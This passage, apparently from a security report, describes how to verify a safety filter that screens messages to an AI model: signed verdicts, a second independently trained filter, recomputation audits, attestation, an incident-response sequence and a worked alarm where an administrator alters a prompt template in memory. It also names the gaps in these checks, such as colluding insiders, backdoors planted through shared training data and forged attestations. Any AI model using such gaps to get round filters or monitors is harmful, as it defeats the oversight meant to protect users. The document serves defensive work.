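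- signed verdicts, checked by an enforcement point that another team runs
- a daily comparison of the filter's log with the model server's log
- 100 known-answer tests a day, from a pool that the filter team can't read
- a 1% recomputation audit on servers with their own administrators
- a second filter, trained on separate data, that reads every message and raises alarms

Signing and checking a verdict adds about a millisecond to a 0.4-second check. The second filter needs about five machines and accounts for nearly 99% of the added computation. The developer could drop it and raise the audit rate to 10%, which would take about a tenth as much added computation. But an insider who can add training examples could plant a backdoor in the first filter before it is tested, and of these checks only the second filter is likely to expose that.

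Two colluding employees could still approve a bad change. The checks would also miss a backdoor planted in both filters through shared data, and they might miss a mark that the attacker uses only once if the second filter misses that message.

### An auditor who distrusts the operator

Here the adversary controls the machines, the settings, the logs and the staff, so the auditor needs evidence from outside the operator's control. At minimum, the auditor needs an attestation covering the filter, its settings, the graphics processor and the code that releases answers. The auditor must also register and seal the chips before the operator first handles them. A network tap should feed a locked server that re-runs 1% of messages, and users' apps should send that server hashes of their messages so that the operator can't withhold any. The auditor also needs a third party's count of model calls and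 a supply of test messages sent from ordinary accounts.

Based on chatbot benchmarks, running the filter in a TEE would add roughly 0.05 to 0.23 seconds to each check. The auditor's server is a small expense, but inspectors, seals and site visits probably cost far more. If the supplier won't give the auditor the weights, cryptographic proofs can replace the re-runs for a few selected messages.

An auditor can't yet simply order this arrangement. Ansari found that none of the four providers offered attested inference through its ordinary interface. Ansari also considers attestation blocked under industry self-regulation, where no independent body exists to verify it.

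Ansari's "adequate" rating against a medium-capability deployer seems too high for an operator that owns its servers and can afford equipment to extract attestation keys. The auditor could still miss attestations forged with a key stolen before the seals went on, or a small second deployment without a filter. Against a state, the auditor should treat technical evidence as a supplement to inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence.

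### What to do when a check fails

A failed check may turn out to be harmless, but the operator can't know that at first. The order of the response steps therefore matters, because some are easy to reverse and others destroy evidence.

1. Stop relying on the filter. The enforcement point removes it from the approved list, then either withholds content or follows a separate filter. If an intruder may still have access, the operator also blocks the accounts involved.
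2. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the running filter's memory before anyone restarts it, then the disks, logs and access records. People outside the filter team should keep the copies. Ansari draws a similar lesson from aviation, where investigators are separate from airlines and regulators.
3. Rule out rounding. Staff re-run the disputed messages several times on a trusted copy, using every approved type of hardware, and compare the gap with the range seen in honest runs.
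4. Bound the affected period. It starts when the operator can last show that the filter was intact, which may be well before the first wrong verdict anyone has found.
5. Re-filter the logged content from that period with the trusted copy, and examine what the service should have withheld.
6. Replace every signing key and password that the attacker could have reached. This can wait until now only because the enforcement point stopped accepting the filter's records in step 1.
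7. Restore the filter from a verified build on clean hardware, and test it before it decides anything.

An outside auditor can't carry out most of these steps, so the auditor's agreement with the operator has to require them in advance.

### One alarm from detection to restored service

Each morning at the large developer's service, a trusted copy of the first filter re-scores the roughly 950 messages from the previous day that only the second filter would have blocked. At 06:00 on a Thursday, it finds nine mismatches. The logged scores for these messages are about 0.03, but the trusted copy scores them at about 0.995.

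At 06:04, the engineer on duty removes the first filter from the approved list. The second filter already reads every message, so the enforcement point can follow its verdicts immediately and users notice nothing. By 06:40, staff have copied the memory of all five filter servers. The logs show that server 3 judged all nine messages.

The engineer then re-runs each message 20 times on both approved types of graphics processor. Honest scores never differ by more than 0.01, so rounding can't explain a gap of 0.965. If the gap had been 0.01 on a message close to the threshold, the engineer would have restored the first filter, and the service would have lost very little.

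The copied memory shows that somebody with administrator rights caused the failure by changing the prompt template on server 3 after the server had loaded it. The file on disk is still correct, so the check at loading had passed. A restart would have erased the only trace of the change.

Server 3 last loaded verified files on Saturday at 06:00. It handles 200,000 messages a day, so the affected period covers about a million. Re-running them takes about five and a half hours on 20 rented processors. The first altered verdict dates from Wednesday at 09:40. Server 3 had passed eleven messages that the trusted copy blocks, including two from early Thursday. All eleven contain the same odd phrase and come from one account. A search for the phrase finds a twelfth message, which the trusted copy also misses. Staff suspend the account and read the answers to all twelve messages to find out what the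 attacker obtained.

Each server has its own signing key, but the same administrator account could access all five servers, so the operator replaces all the keys and the account's password. The operator accepts records that server 3 signed since Saturday as evidence only where the re-run confirmed them.

Server 3 stays disconnected for the investigators because the intruder may also have changed its firmware. Staff install the verified build on a replacement machine and restart the other four servers from the same build. They then run the known-answer tests and the eleven blocked messages. Overnight, the restored filter judges live traffic, but the service does not act on its verdicts. At 06:00 on Friday, a comparison with the trusted copy shows no mismatches, and two people approve the filter's return to the list.

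If the weights had contained a backdoor before the tests, the trusted copy would have contained it too, and only a search for unusual phrases could have detected it. The service would then have no clean build to restore and would have to rely on the second filter until the developer trained a replacement on checked data.
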